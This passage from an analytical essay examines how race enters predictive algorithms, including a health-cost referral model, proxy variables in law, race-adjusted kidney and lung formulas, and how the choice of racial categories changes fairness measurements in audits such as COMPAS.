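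Black patients made up 17.7% of those automatically selected. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%. The simulation relied on how ill people turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained new models that still excluded race and differed only in what they predicted. The share of Black patients selected changed less than in the simulation, but still substantially.

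| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the original bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

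The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers predicted a combination of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%.

This historical result covers one product and does not show how hospitals' current tools behave. But the same thing could happen wherever a convenient measure misses more of what matters for one group than for another. An obvious candidate is a policing model that predicts arrests because no full record of crimes exists.

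### A cycle with some uncertain links

A model that learns from existing inequality may also help maintain it. Benthall and the sociologist Bruce Haynes describe a cycle of classification and inequality with four links, and a model could enter it at several points.

| Link in the cycle | Lending model | Policing model |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions assign people to races | No direct role if it is race-blind | Sends officers to make arrests, and they record a race |
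| Society separates the races | Refuses mortgages that would let southern families move north | Gives more southerners criminal records, which landlords may check |
| Separated groups get unequal chances | Charges southerners more for credit | Leads to more arrests in the south for the same conduct |
| Unequal outcomes support the categories | Learns from defaults that high interest helped to cause | Learns from arrests that heavy patrols helped to produce |

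There is strong historical evidence that American institutions assigned people to races and separated them. The law limited naturalisation by race, and many states segregated schools and banned interracial marriage. As evidence of unequal chances, Benthall and Haynes cite a 2018 study by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, which found that Black children were less likely than white children to move up the income ladder and more likely to move down it. This was true even among children who had two parents with similar income, education and wealth, lived on the same block and attended the same school. The gap was entirely among men. The study is good evidence of unequal chances, but it also suggests that segregated housing cannot be the whole explanation, since the gap remained among children on the same block.

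The evidence that unequal outcomes sustain racial categories is weaker. Benthall and Haynes cite Saperstein and Penner's disputed finding about prison and recorded race, and a study in which Hungarians of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were in economic hardship. Both concern individuals who change category, and neither shows that unequal outcomes sustain the categories themselves, though that seems plausible.

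The idea that a lending or policing model speeds up the whole cycle is also conjecture. Each step in the table could happen, but the size of the effect would depend on how many people the model affects and on what lenders and police would have done without it. Benthall and Haynes acknowledge that their diagram is an oversimplification.

### What makes a variable a proxy?

Before removing racial proxies from a model, someone has to decide which variables are proxies. The simplest test is correlation with race, but in a segregated society nearly every input is correlated with race to some degree, so that person also has to choose how strong the correlation must be for a variable to count as a proxy.

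Gamal shows that American courts are inconsistent about what they accept as a proxy for race. In *Williams v. Dart*, Black defendants sued the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, for keeping them in jail after judges had granted them bail. He had considered their neighbourhoods, arrest histories and current charges. Four in five of the more than 80 people he held this way were Black. A federal appeals court accepted neighbourhood as a plausible proxy for race because Chicago is so segregated, and arrest history because of evidence about whom its police arrested. It did not accept the charges, because nobody had explained how they acted as a proxy. Gamal points out that racial disparities in charging are also well documented.

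Another test is whether a variable is functionally equivalent to race, meaning that it does the same job. Oklahoma once required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted people whose ancestors could vote before the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial restrictions on voting. The exemption did not mention race, but it functioned as an exemption for white people.

The test is harder to apply when people disagree about a rule's purpose. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a Hawaiian law that let only descendants of the islands' 1778 inhabitants elect the trustees of an agency managing resources for Indigenous Hawaiians. The law allowed a white person with one such ancestor among 64 to vote but excluded a Polynesian with none. The Court nevertheless held that ancestry was a proxy for race and likened the law to Oklahoma's. Two dissenting justices thought the laws had opposite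 purposes, because Oklahoma had shut Black people out of politics while Hawaii was returning some power to a people who had lost their sovereignty.

Other judges have used much narrower tests. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas argued that laws passed after the Civil War to help "freedmen" were race-neutral. He called the word an "under-inclusive proxy for race" because it left out Black Americans who had never been slaves. If a variable must match race exactly to count as racial, probably no input to a model will qualify. In a case about a Black woman who lost a job offer because she would not cut off her locks, a federal appeals court held that the law protected racial traits that were "a matter of birth, and not culture". By that standard, neither an address nor an arrest could be a proxy for race.

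Gamal concludes that judges rely on their own common sense about race, and that programmers now do the same with less scrutiny. A developer who deletes zip codes but keeps arrest records makes a judgement much like the one in *Williams v. Dart*, but does not have to publish the reasons for it.

The US government's 2022 settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, left much of this judgement to the company. After the dispute over "ethnic affinity", Meta agreed to remove advertising options "semantically or conceptually related to" protected groups. It could still group users by their behaviour, as long as the names of the groups did not suggest race. Gamal grants that this makes deliberate exclusion harder, but objects that it makes whether a group counts as a proxy depend on its name. She also argues that Meta's new groups are themselves racial because they sort people for unequal opportunities.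 That seems too broad a use of "racial", since Haslanger's definition of a racialised group requires bodily features that people take as evidence of ancestry, and an interest in cooking is not a bodily feature.

### Can a programmer subtract race from the data?

Some economists and legal scholars propose a statistical method that doesn't require deciding which inputs are proxies for race. The programmer first estimates a model that includes race, so that the other inputs don't stand in for it. When the model scores a person, the programmer replaces that person's value for race with the population average. Supporters say this removes racial effects from the inputs.

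For the lender in the example, the first step gives this equation, in which *S* is 1 for people in the south and *R* is 1 for Black borrowers:

Risk = 5% + 2% × *S* + 10% × *R*

Half of the borrowers are Black, so the lender sets *R* to 0.5 for everyone.

| | Race-blind model | Purged model |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the north | 7% | 10% |
| Score in the south | 15% | 12% |
| Average score, white borrowers | 8.6% | 10.4% |
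| Average score, Black borrowers | 13.4% | 11.6% |
| Gap between the groups | 4.8 points | 1.2 points |

The address now counts for only its own 2 points. This makes the lender's predictions less accurate, since it expects 12% of southerners to default when 15% will. The lender also needs to know borrowers' races to estimate the model, which is legally awkward in a country that restricts the use of race in decisions. Xiang (2021) suggests that causal methods may fit US law better, because the legal test is whether someone made a decision "because of" race, and these methods could use race to cancel its effects.

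Purging also leaves the remaining 2 points in place. If the south is riskier because banks and employers avoided Black neighbourhoods, those points have a racial history too, but the method treats them as a neutral effect of address. Purging would not turn a prediction of cost into a prediction of illness either. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that they did not need to decorrelate the inputs from race in their case, because the problem was what the algorithm had learned to predict.

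Gamal makes the more basic objection that subtracting race from an address assumes the two are separate, when officials have used many so-called proxies to decide what race people were. Nineteenth-century courts examined hair and noses. Census takers had instructions to count people of mixed white and American Indian descent as white if they lived among white people and shared their "habits of life", and as Indian if they lived among Indians. The judges in Thind's case considered his caste and birthplace. Gamal therefore thinks these features were part of what it was to be of a given race.

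If she is right, "removing the proxies" has no neutral meaning. Someone has to decide which features are part of race and which merely accompany it, and that depends on what they think race is. Someone who defines race by ancestry will treat an address as a separate fact, while someone who defines it by social position may see living in a segregated neighbourhood as part of being Black in that city. Under the second definition, removing every feature of that kind would leave little to call race.

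Her historical examples do not establish this for every variable. Officials used addresses to decide the race of some people they found hard to classify, but the man from Broward County would still be Black if he moved to a white neighbourhood. Many modern inputs, such as online purchases, have presumably never been used to decide anyone's race. Gamal also says that she does not object to the statistics. An economist could reply that the method removes whatever a particular race column adds to the prediction, which is a clear enough task. But a column of self-identified race and one filled in by officers could produce two different purged models, and the economist would have no statistical reason to call either free of race.

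### Is a decision based on a correlated factor a decision based on race?

In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) defends "thick constructivism", the view that a race is a social position people occupy because of certain bodily traits. Statistical regularities show what that position is. For Black Americans, these might include living in segregated neighbourhoods and being arrested more often. On Hu's account, someone who acts on the correlations that make up the position is acting on race itself. Hu thinks the usual approach, which is to identify the causal effects of race and then ask which of them count as discrimination, fails because it avoids the question of what race is.

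To be a slave is to be owned by another person, so a law against trading with "anyone whom another person owns" would classify people by slavery itself, not by a proxy for it. If living in the south of a lender's city is similarly part of what it is to be Black there, then a lender who charges residents of the south more is making a decision based on race, even if nobody at the company has thought about race.

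The white borrower in the south complicates this, because he gets the same 15% score as his Black neighbour for the same reason. *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?* (Singh and Wodak 2024) argues that when someone suffers discrimination because their race was mistaken, the explanation must be the same as when the discriminator gets it right, so the victim's actual race cannot be the best explanation. The lender has not mistaken anyone's race, but its treatment of the two neighbours also has a single explanation. Hu's account can perhaps accommodate this by considering which correlations the lender acted on rather than the race of the person affected. The white borrower would then have lost out through a decision based on a race that is not his, which sounds odd but is similar to a landlord turning away a white caller because he sounds Black on the telephone.

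A more serious objection is that thick constructivism turns nearly every unequal outcome into racial discrimination. Hu's definition covers only the correlations that constitute the social position, so an accidental correlation between race and, say, a brand of toothpaste would not count. But this limit excludes little in the cases people argue about, because lenders, employers, hospitals and courts mostly use income, education, health and criminal records, which are the things most likely to constitute a position in society.

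Her defenders could accept this and say that a decision based on race is not always wrong. They would need to say so about the health programme, because White patients in the study had 1.2 active chronic conditions on average and Black patients had 1.9. If poorer health is part of the social position of Black Americans, a hospital acts on race whether it selects patients by illness or by cost. Yet selecting by illness was the remedy for selecting by cost. Thick constructivism may correctly describe both decisions, but it needs another principle to explain why one is better.

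Kassam and Marino propose asking whether using an algorithm deepens or reduces existing racial inequality. This test favours selecting patients by illness, and it avoids having to decide which inputs are really race. But it requires forecasting social effects, and there is little evidence on how models affect the cycle of inequality. Cheaper loans in the south, for example, might help families build wealth or leave more of them with debts they cannot repay.

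In American law, a broad definition of race can also work against the people it is meant to protect, as it did in *Rice v. Cayetano*. After the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in college admissions in 2023, universities had reason to look for race-neutral ways to recruit a diverse class. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* explains that legal doctrine gives conflicting answers about whether they may do so deliberately. If choosing people by neighbourhood counts as choosing them by race, a university that recruits from poor Black neighbourhoods could face the same charge as the lender.

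Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid this question by bringing a disparate impact claim, which challenges a policy for its unequal results and doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on such claims as far as possible, and that December the Justice Department removed them from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. For people who rely on federal enforcement, the outcome may now depend more on whether a court will call a variable a proxy for race.

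## What happened when medical formulas treated race as biology?

American lenders leave race out of their models because the law restricts its use. In medicine, however, several common formulas long included the patient's race and adjusted the result for it, supposedly to correct for biological differences. Hospitals have been removing these adjustments since about 2020, which has let researchers compare the formulas' predictions with and without race.

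### How the kidney formula used race

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring GFR directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, but it is also higher in people who have more muscle or eat more meat, so two people with the same creatinine level can have different GFRs.

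In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published what became a standard equation. It had pooled ten studies in which 8,254 people had their GFR measured directly, and used regression to find the combination of creatinine, age, sex and race that best matched the measurements. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equation is:

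GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* explains that the factor of 1.159 came from the data, in which Black participants had a measured GFR about 16% higher, on average, than other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. A 1999 equation had already included a similar factor. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, that earlier factor relied on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about why their creatinine levels differed.

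The two groups in the 2009 data differed in other ways too. Among the Black participants, 11% had diabetes, compared with 37% of the others, and 3% were being assessed as kidney donors, compared with 17% of the others. Adding diabetes or weight to the equation barely improved its predictions, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

Suppose the man from Broward County is 60 and has a creatinine level of 3.3. Without the factor, his estimated GFR is 19. If the laboratory records him as Black, it multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 22. American patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20, so a white man of the same age with the same creatinine level could start and he could not. If he had one Black and one white parent, the equation would still give either 19 or 22, depending on what someone had entered in the race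 column.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate...*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. These patients reached the threshold for transplant eligibility sooner when the estimate of their glomerular filtration rate (GFR) left out the race coefficient. The usual estimates matched directly measured GFR rather poorly, with or without the coefficient.

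### What the 2021 equation changed

Some hospitals responded to criticism by deleting the factor and giving everyone the result for non-Black patients. CKD-EPI instead fitted a new equation to its original data without using race, and published it in 2021. It tested all three versions on 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in each group.

| Equation | Black participants | Everyone else |
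|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation is about as wrong for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. The gap between the groups' errors rose from 3.2 to 7.6, whether CKD-EPI deleted the race factor or fitted a new equation.

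This happened because the same creatinine level corresponded to a different average GFR in each group, and a single equation has to pass somewhere between the two. CKD-EPI varied the share of Black participants in the original data from none to all, which moved the error from one group to the other without narrowing the gap.

The new equation puts the man from Broward County at 21, so he still can't join the queue, though he is closer to qualifying. A white man with the same blood test result, who qualified under the 2009 equation, no longer does. European laboratories might report 19 for either man, because Europe's federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation without the Black factor, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes.

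Only a direct measurement could show which of these estimates is closest. In the 2021 test, at least 85% of estimates from every equation were within 30% of the measured value, but that is a generous margin. For someone whose true GFR was 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 would count as accurate.

### Giving back waiting time

In June 2022, the network that runs the US transplant list required hospitals to use race-free estimates for new registrations, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. This did not help Black patients who were already on the list and had joined it late. From January 2023, hospitals therefore had to search old laboratory results for the date when each of these patients would have qualified without the factor, and credit them with the lost time.

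A team led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi studied 181,314 transplant candidates to see whether this worked. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years, and that transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began.

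The transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly, although moving some people up a queue normally moves others back. One possible reason is that the country was carrying out more transplants overall. The result is good evidence that the correction helped Black patients without doing much harm to anyone else, though a small harm could have gone undetected.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received a correction. Some may never have been eligible, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others probably lacked the paperwork. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black Patients* found 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 got waiting time back, including one who gained 21 years, and 104 had no suitable laboratory records.

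Hospitals also needed the race column to correct patients' waiting times, because it showed whom the old equation had treated as Black.

### Lung function and the meaning of "normal"

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Because taller people have larger lungs and lungs weaken with age, software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same height, age and sex. For years, the software also took race into account. *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* lists four race-specific equations, for White, Black, North East Asian and South East Asian patients, among those published by the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group.

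The lung-function equation for Black patients predicted that they would exhale less air than the equation for white patients did. In an example with invented figures, two men have the same height and age, and a clinic treats any result below 80% of the predicted value as a sign of impairment.

| | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Air blown out | 3.0 litres | 3.2 litres |
| Race-specific expected value | 3.6 litres | 4.2 litres |
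| Result | 83%, normal | 76%, impaired |
| Race-neutral expected value | 3.9 litres | 3.9 litres |
| Result | 77%, impaired | 82%, normal |

Under the race-specific equations, the man who blew out more air gets the diagnosis. Under the race-neutral one, they swap places.

The Global Lung Function Initiative published its race-neutral equation in 2022, and the American Thoracic Society recommended it in April 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that the new equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones. Nobody has to choose a race for the patient any more, but the expected value still depends on which groups the researchers sampled and how much weight they gave each.

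*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied race-specific and race-neutral equations to the same Black and white patients. Switching to the race-neutral equations increased the number of Black patients classified as having restriction, meaning lungs that hold too little air, by nearly 40%. It also moved more than 20% of Black patients into a more severe category.

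In 2024, James Diao and colleagues estimated that, across the United States, the new equation could change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing, whether 2.28 million are eligible for certain jobs, and how much disability compensation 413,000 veterans receive. One broad class of impairment would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people. Disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

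A diagnosis can bring treatment or money, but it can also lead to a firefighter losing a job or a surgeon deciding not to operate. The new equation can therefore help or harm patients of either race. A Black firefighter with healthy lungs might reasonably prefer the old values, while a Black veteran with damaged lungs would prefer the new ones.

Race-specific lung function values compare people with others more like themselves, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, because what is typical of a group may not be healthy. If dirty air and poor housing have reduced a group's average lung function, a standard based on that group will count the damage as normal.

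*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reviews evidence that low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, and that adjusting for race does not improve the prediction of later illness or of complications after surgery. The adjustment may also cause doctors to miss emphysema in Black patients. The case for dropping race is therefore stronger for lungs than for kidneys, where the race-free equation widened the gap between the groups' errors.

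### Which formulas still use race?

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 review by the health policy organisation KFF, describes how a growing number of medical specialties and institutions are moving away from tools that use race. The table gives four examples.

| Tool | What race did | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Raised the estimate for Black patients | CKD-EPI published a race-free equation in 2021 |
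| Lung function | Changed the value expected of a healthy person | The American Thoracic Society has recommended a race-neutral equation since 2023 |
| Ten-year heart risk | Raised the estimate for Black patients | Race-free equations became standard in March 2026 |
| Death rates at dialysis centres | Changed the number of deaths expected | Medicare stopped collecting some of the data in July 2025 |

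McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh counted at least 40 clinical algorithms that still adjusted for race, according to *Race-based algorithms to guide care are difficult to change*, an article from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Nobody can enforce a common standard, and the people removing the old formulas are often volunteer trainees.

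KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, an earlier brief, noted that the old heart risk calculator gave Black patients a higher risk than otherwise similar patients, which could lead doctors to prescribe Black patients more statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A set of equations called PREVENT has replaced it. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor, welcomes the change as a win for health equity. But if the higher estimates were right about some patients, those patients may now miss a useful drug.

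The dialysis measure assesses clinics rather than patients. Medicare divides the number of deaths at a clinic by the number expected given its patients' characteristics. In American data, Black and Hispanic people on dialysis have tended to live longer than white people on dialysis, so including race lowers the number of deaths expected at a clinic that treats many Black and Hispanic patients. Suppose 20 patients die at such a clinic. If the formula expects 16 deaths with race included and 20 without it, the ratio is 1.25 with race and 1.00 without. Removing race would move the clinic from worse than average to average with no change in its care.

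Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) reports that removing race from the calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres appear better or worse. Xiao's *Removing Race and Ethnicity From Dialysis Mortality Risk Adjustment Changes Facility Performance Rankings* (2026) describes a simulation in which removing race nearly eliminated the differences in mortality ratio between social risk groups. That could mean the old measure was unfair to centres with disadvantaged patients. It could also mean the new one hides poor care, because it predicts shorter survival for Black patients than they usually have.

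Of these changes, the kidney correction has the best evidence about what happened to patients. Besides the national study, Axios' *Philadelphia hospitals drop race-based algorithms* (2024) reported that more than 720 patients in the area had moved up transplant lists and 63 of them had received a kidney that year. The figures for lungs and dialysis centres mostly come from recalculating old results under new rules, so they show who would be classified differently but not whose health would improve.

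Old corrections can also survive in new software. CHCF (2026), a California health care foundation, warned that AI tools could spread existing biases further and make them harder to detect. The kidney factor shows one way this could happen. Many older records contain both a patient's creatinine level and the 2009 estimate. Anyone who also knows the patient's age and sex can calculate the estimate without the factor and divide the recorded estimate by the result. The ratio is about 1.159 for patients the laboratory classified as Black and about 1 for everyone else, so a model trained on these records could learn that classification without a race column.

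### The case for keeping race in a prediction

A variable can make estimates of kidney function more accurate regardless of why it is predictive. Even if the 16% difference came entirely from diet, work and medical care, race would still be correlated with those things, so an equation that ignored it could be less accurate for the average Black patient. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Kidney Function in CKD* (2021) found in a large American study that leaving out both race and genetic ancestry introduced a systematic error into estimates from creatinine, and that adjusting for many other influences on creatinine did not remove it.

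The transplant figures also reflect only one effect of underestimating kidney function, which is that patients can join the waiting list earlier. An estimate that is too low can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce the dose, or a hospital to turn away a healthy kidney donor. The 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients, so they bear more of these harms.

A variable with social causes can still be useful for prediction, but this argument is weaker as a defence of the race factor, because race is seldom the only information available. Laboratories can also measure cystatin C, a protein that cells throughout the body produce and that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. CKD-EPI found that equations using both cystatin C and creatinine, without race, were more accurate than its race-free creatinine equation and had smaller differences between groups.

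Other studies mostly agree. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that estimates based on creatinine alone came within 30% of measured GFR for 82.6% of Black participants and 87.2% of others. Adding cystatin C raised the figure for Black participants to 88.1%. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found the 2021 creatinine equation less accurate for Black people than for white people, but found no evidence of such a difference when the equation included cystatin C.

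The test costs more than creatinine and is less widely available, and smoking and inflammation can affect the result. Using it still seems much better than arguing over which group should bear the error, at least when a patient is close to a threshold that affects their care.

No single blood test can replace race in predicting heart disease, because the risk depends on many parts of a person's life. The PREVENT formula lets doctors add a score for deprivation in the patient's postcode area. This score can capture some of a racial difference in risk if poverty is part of the cause, and it also applies to poor white patients. But a neighbourhood's score may be wrong for an individual patient, and a postcode can indicate race, as it does in lending. Researchers have to test for each formula whether a social variable predicts better than race.

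A race factor can make estimates more accurate on average without describing anything that all members of the group share. African ancestry varies widely among Americans who identify as Black, yet the 2009 equation multiplied all their results by the same number. If 1.159 measured an inherited property of Black people, it should be about the same in every study. But the earlier equation used about 1.21, and a rough calculation from CKD-EPI's 2021 test suggests that about 1.1 would have fitted those participants better. In the English study, removing the factor did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people.

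Different laboratory methods and small samples may explain some of this variation, and inherited differences may still contribute to creatinine levels, as they do to lung function. But the regression behind the 2009 equation could only show that two groups of study participants differed on average. People who interpreted that difference added the idea that Black people naturally have more muscle.

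## How much does a fairness result depend on how race is defined?

A group fairness measure can change when people move from one group to another, even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose an officer recorded 400 defendants as Black and 500 as white, and none of the 900 reoffended. A tool wrongly flagged 160 of those recorded as Black as likely to reoffend. Of those recorded as white, 400 also call themselves white, and the tool wrongly flagged 80 of them. The other 100 call themselves Hispanic, and the tool wrongly flagged 50 of them.

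| How the analyst treats the 100 | False positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate group | Black 40%, white 20%, Hispanic 50% | 20 points between Black and white |
| As white, like the officer | Black 40%, white 26% | 14 points |
| As non-white | Non-white 42%, white 20% | 22 points |

The company that sells the tool would presumably prefer the second row. The largest gap, 30 points, is between Hispanic and white defendants, and an analyst can find it only by treating Hispanic people as a separate group.

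American courts produce records much like this officer's. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, linked court and prison records to census and Social Security data, where race was mostly reported by the person or their family. Courts had recorded only 15 to 16% of Hispanic people as Hispanic and most often recorded the rest as white. Prisons had recorded 67% as Hispanic, probably because staff use race to try to keep rival gangs apart. In Florida, both courts and prisons recorded only a minority of Hispanic people as Hispanic, so some of the "Caucasian" defendants in ProPublica's data may well have called themselves Hispanic.

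The team also used the linked data to re-estimate federal prison statistics. The official figures may have understated the number of white prisoners in 2018 by 20% and the number of Black prisoners by 17%. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, they may have understated the imprisonment rate since 2010 by 46%. The new figures also depend on how the team resolved disagreements between a person's linked records. When no answer was the most common, the team counted the person as Hispanic if any record listed them as Hispanic.

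### Four groups or 26

Broad categories can hide differences even when everyone reports their own race. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, studied about 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. Patients could choose a broad category, such as "Asian", or a narrower one, such as "Asian - Chinese", so the researchers could check the same risk scores across four broad groups and across 26 narrower ones.

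They used models that predicted three outcomes, such as whether a patient would be admitted to hospital, and judged them by four measures of performance. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more among the narrower groups within a broad group than among the four broad groups. Brazilians, whom the hospital's scheme counts as white, got worse predictions than white patients as a whole for all three outcomes. But only 820 of the about 126,000 white patients were Brazilian, so they hardly affected the white average.

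Chance variation could have produced this pattern, since it is larger in small groups, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the broad groups cut down to the size of the narrow ones. The pattern remained. The study covers one hospital, and 92% of white patients and 83% of Black patients chose only a broad category. Still, the study is good evidence that an audit by broad group can miss differences as large as the ones it reports.

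Narrow racial categories are more clearly useful for measuring a gap between groups than for reducing it. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) compares models trained with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders labelled as one group, as two groups or as more than ten. The researchers always measured the gap across the narrowest groups, but training on the narrowest labels did not always produce the smallest gap.

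### How researchers choose their categories

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers mentioning race that were presented from 2018 to 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Of these, 24 used specific racial categories, with 14 different schemes among them. Another 12 left the groups abstract, for someone else to specify later.

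| Scheme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

Some papers used more than one scheme, and none used the exact list from the US census. Only nine of the 24 papers gave any reason for their categories. One kept the list that the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office already used, and another reduced race to two values because some algorithms could not handle more. A third paper had no data on any protected attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset.

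A study of policing in Chicago and a study of lending in Hawaii may need different lists of racial categories, so a difference between lists is not necessarily a mistake. But readers cannot judge whether a list suits a study unless the researchers explain why they chose it.

Researchers also divide up the same dataset in different ways. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found 69 papers that used the COMPAS data, and 59 of them gave enough detail to show how they had handled race. They did so in eight ways. Thirty-eight papers dropped some racial groups, 20 merged some, and one kept all six. Of the 59 papers, 53 ended up with two groups.

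Two papers that both compare "African-American" defendants with one other group may therefore be using different comparison groups. In the ProPublica file described earlier, that group could be the 2,103 white defendants or all 2,997 defendants who are not African-American, about 30% of whom are not white.

Regrouping people can also change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues ranked 13 models on data from a Portuguese bank, using seven combinations of dataset version and protected groups taken from earlier papers. The rankings by accuracy were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order. The rankings by fairness had an average correlation of only 0.04, so a model's rank under one combination was almost no help in predicting its rank under another. But the protected attributes were age, job and marital status. Switching from age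 to marital status is a bigger change than redefining race, so the effect for race alone would probably be smaller.

Mickel trained six race-blind models on the COMPAS data, varying which racial groups were in the training data, and tested all six on the same people. The predictions could change from model to model, unlike in the example with 900 defendants.

| Groups in the training data | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | Gap | False positive rate, Hispanic |
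|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 39.7% | 15.2% | 24.5 points | 22.8% |
| Black, white | 41.0% | 15.6% | 25.4 points | 22.8% |
| White, Hispanic, Other | 35.1% | 14.4% | 20.7 points | 15.8% |
| White, Hispanic | 34.8% | 12.3% | 22.5 points | 15.8% |
| Black, Hispanic, Other | 41.3% | 16.5% | 24.8 points | 21.1% |
| Black, Hispanic | 41.6% | 16.9% | 24.7 points | 21.1% |

The gap between Black and white defendants stayed between about 21 and 25 points, although Mickel emphasises how much the results vary. The rate for Hispanic defendants seems to vary more, but the percentages imply that only 57 Hispanic people in the test had not reoffended, so the whole range is the difference between 9 and 13 people. The labels are more worrying, because a developer could describe the third and fourth models as "white/non-white", as Mickel does, without mentioning that the training data included no Black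 defendants.

### Small groups and people of more than one race

All six of Mickel's models were right about every Asian and Native American defendant. This is very weak evidence that they are accurate for these groups, because the test set probably included about six Asian and two Native American defendants. A model that is wrong about 39% of Asian defendants would still have a 5% chance of being right about all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

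For larger groups, the usual margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* people is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the false positive rate is 20%, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points for a group of 2,500 people and 16 points for a group of 25. Analysts often merge or drop small groups for this reason. Merging makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is then an average over people whom the system may treat quite differently. Simson and colleagues recommend keeping the groups separate and reporting how uncertain each result is, which at least shows readers where more data is needed.

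Larger datasets only partly solve the problem of small groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) lists the groups in several datasets that researchers use for fairness audits. In one test set on income, American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders form a single group of 509 people, compared with 24,125 white people. A mortgage dataset has a group of 131 people who belong to two or more minority races. Only eight of them had a negative outcome, so a false positive rate for this group would be based on those eight people.

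*Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) reduces detailed answers about race and ethnicity to five groups. Patients in its health data had given 8 different answers about their race and 48 about their ethnicity, but the sample was too small to divide people by both race and Hispanic origin.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle multiracial people, but most papers don't explain that choice. Of the 24 papers with specific racial categories that Abdu and colleagues studied, only three did. One labeled multiracial people "mixed", one put them under "other" and one left them out.

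Adding 100 people who identify as both Black and white to the first example shows how such choices can affect the result. None of them reoffended, but the tool wrongly flagged 30 of them. The Hispanic defendants remain a separate group.

| Rule for the multiracial defendants | Black rate | White rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Count them as Black | 38% | 20% | 18 points |
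| Count them in both groups | 38% | 22% | 16 points |

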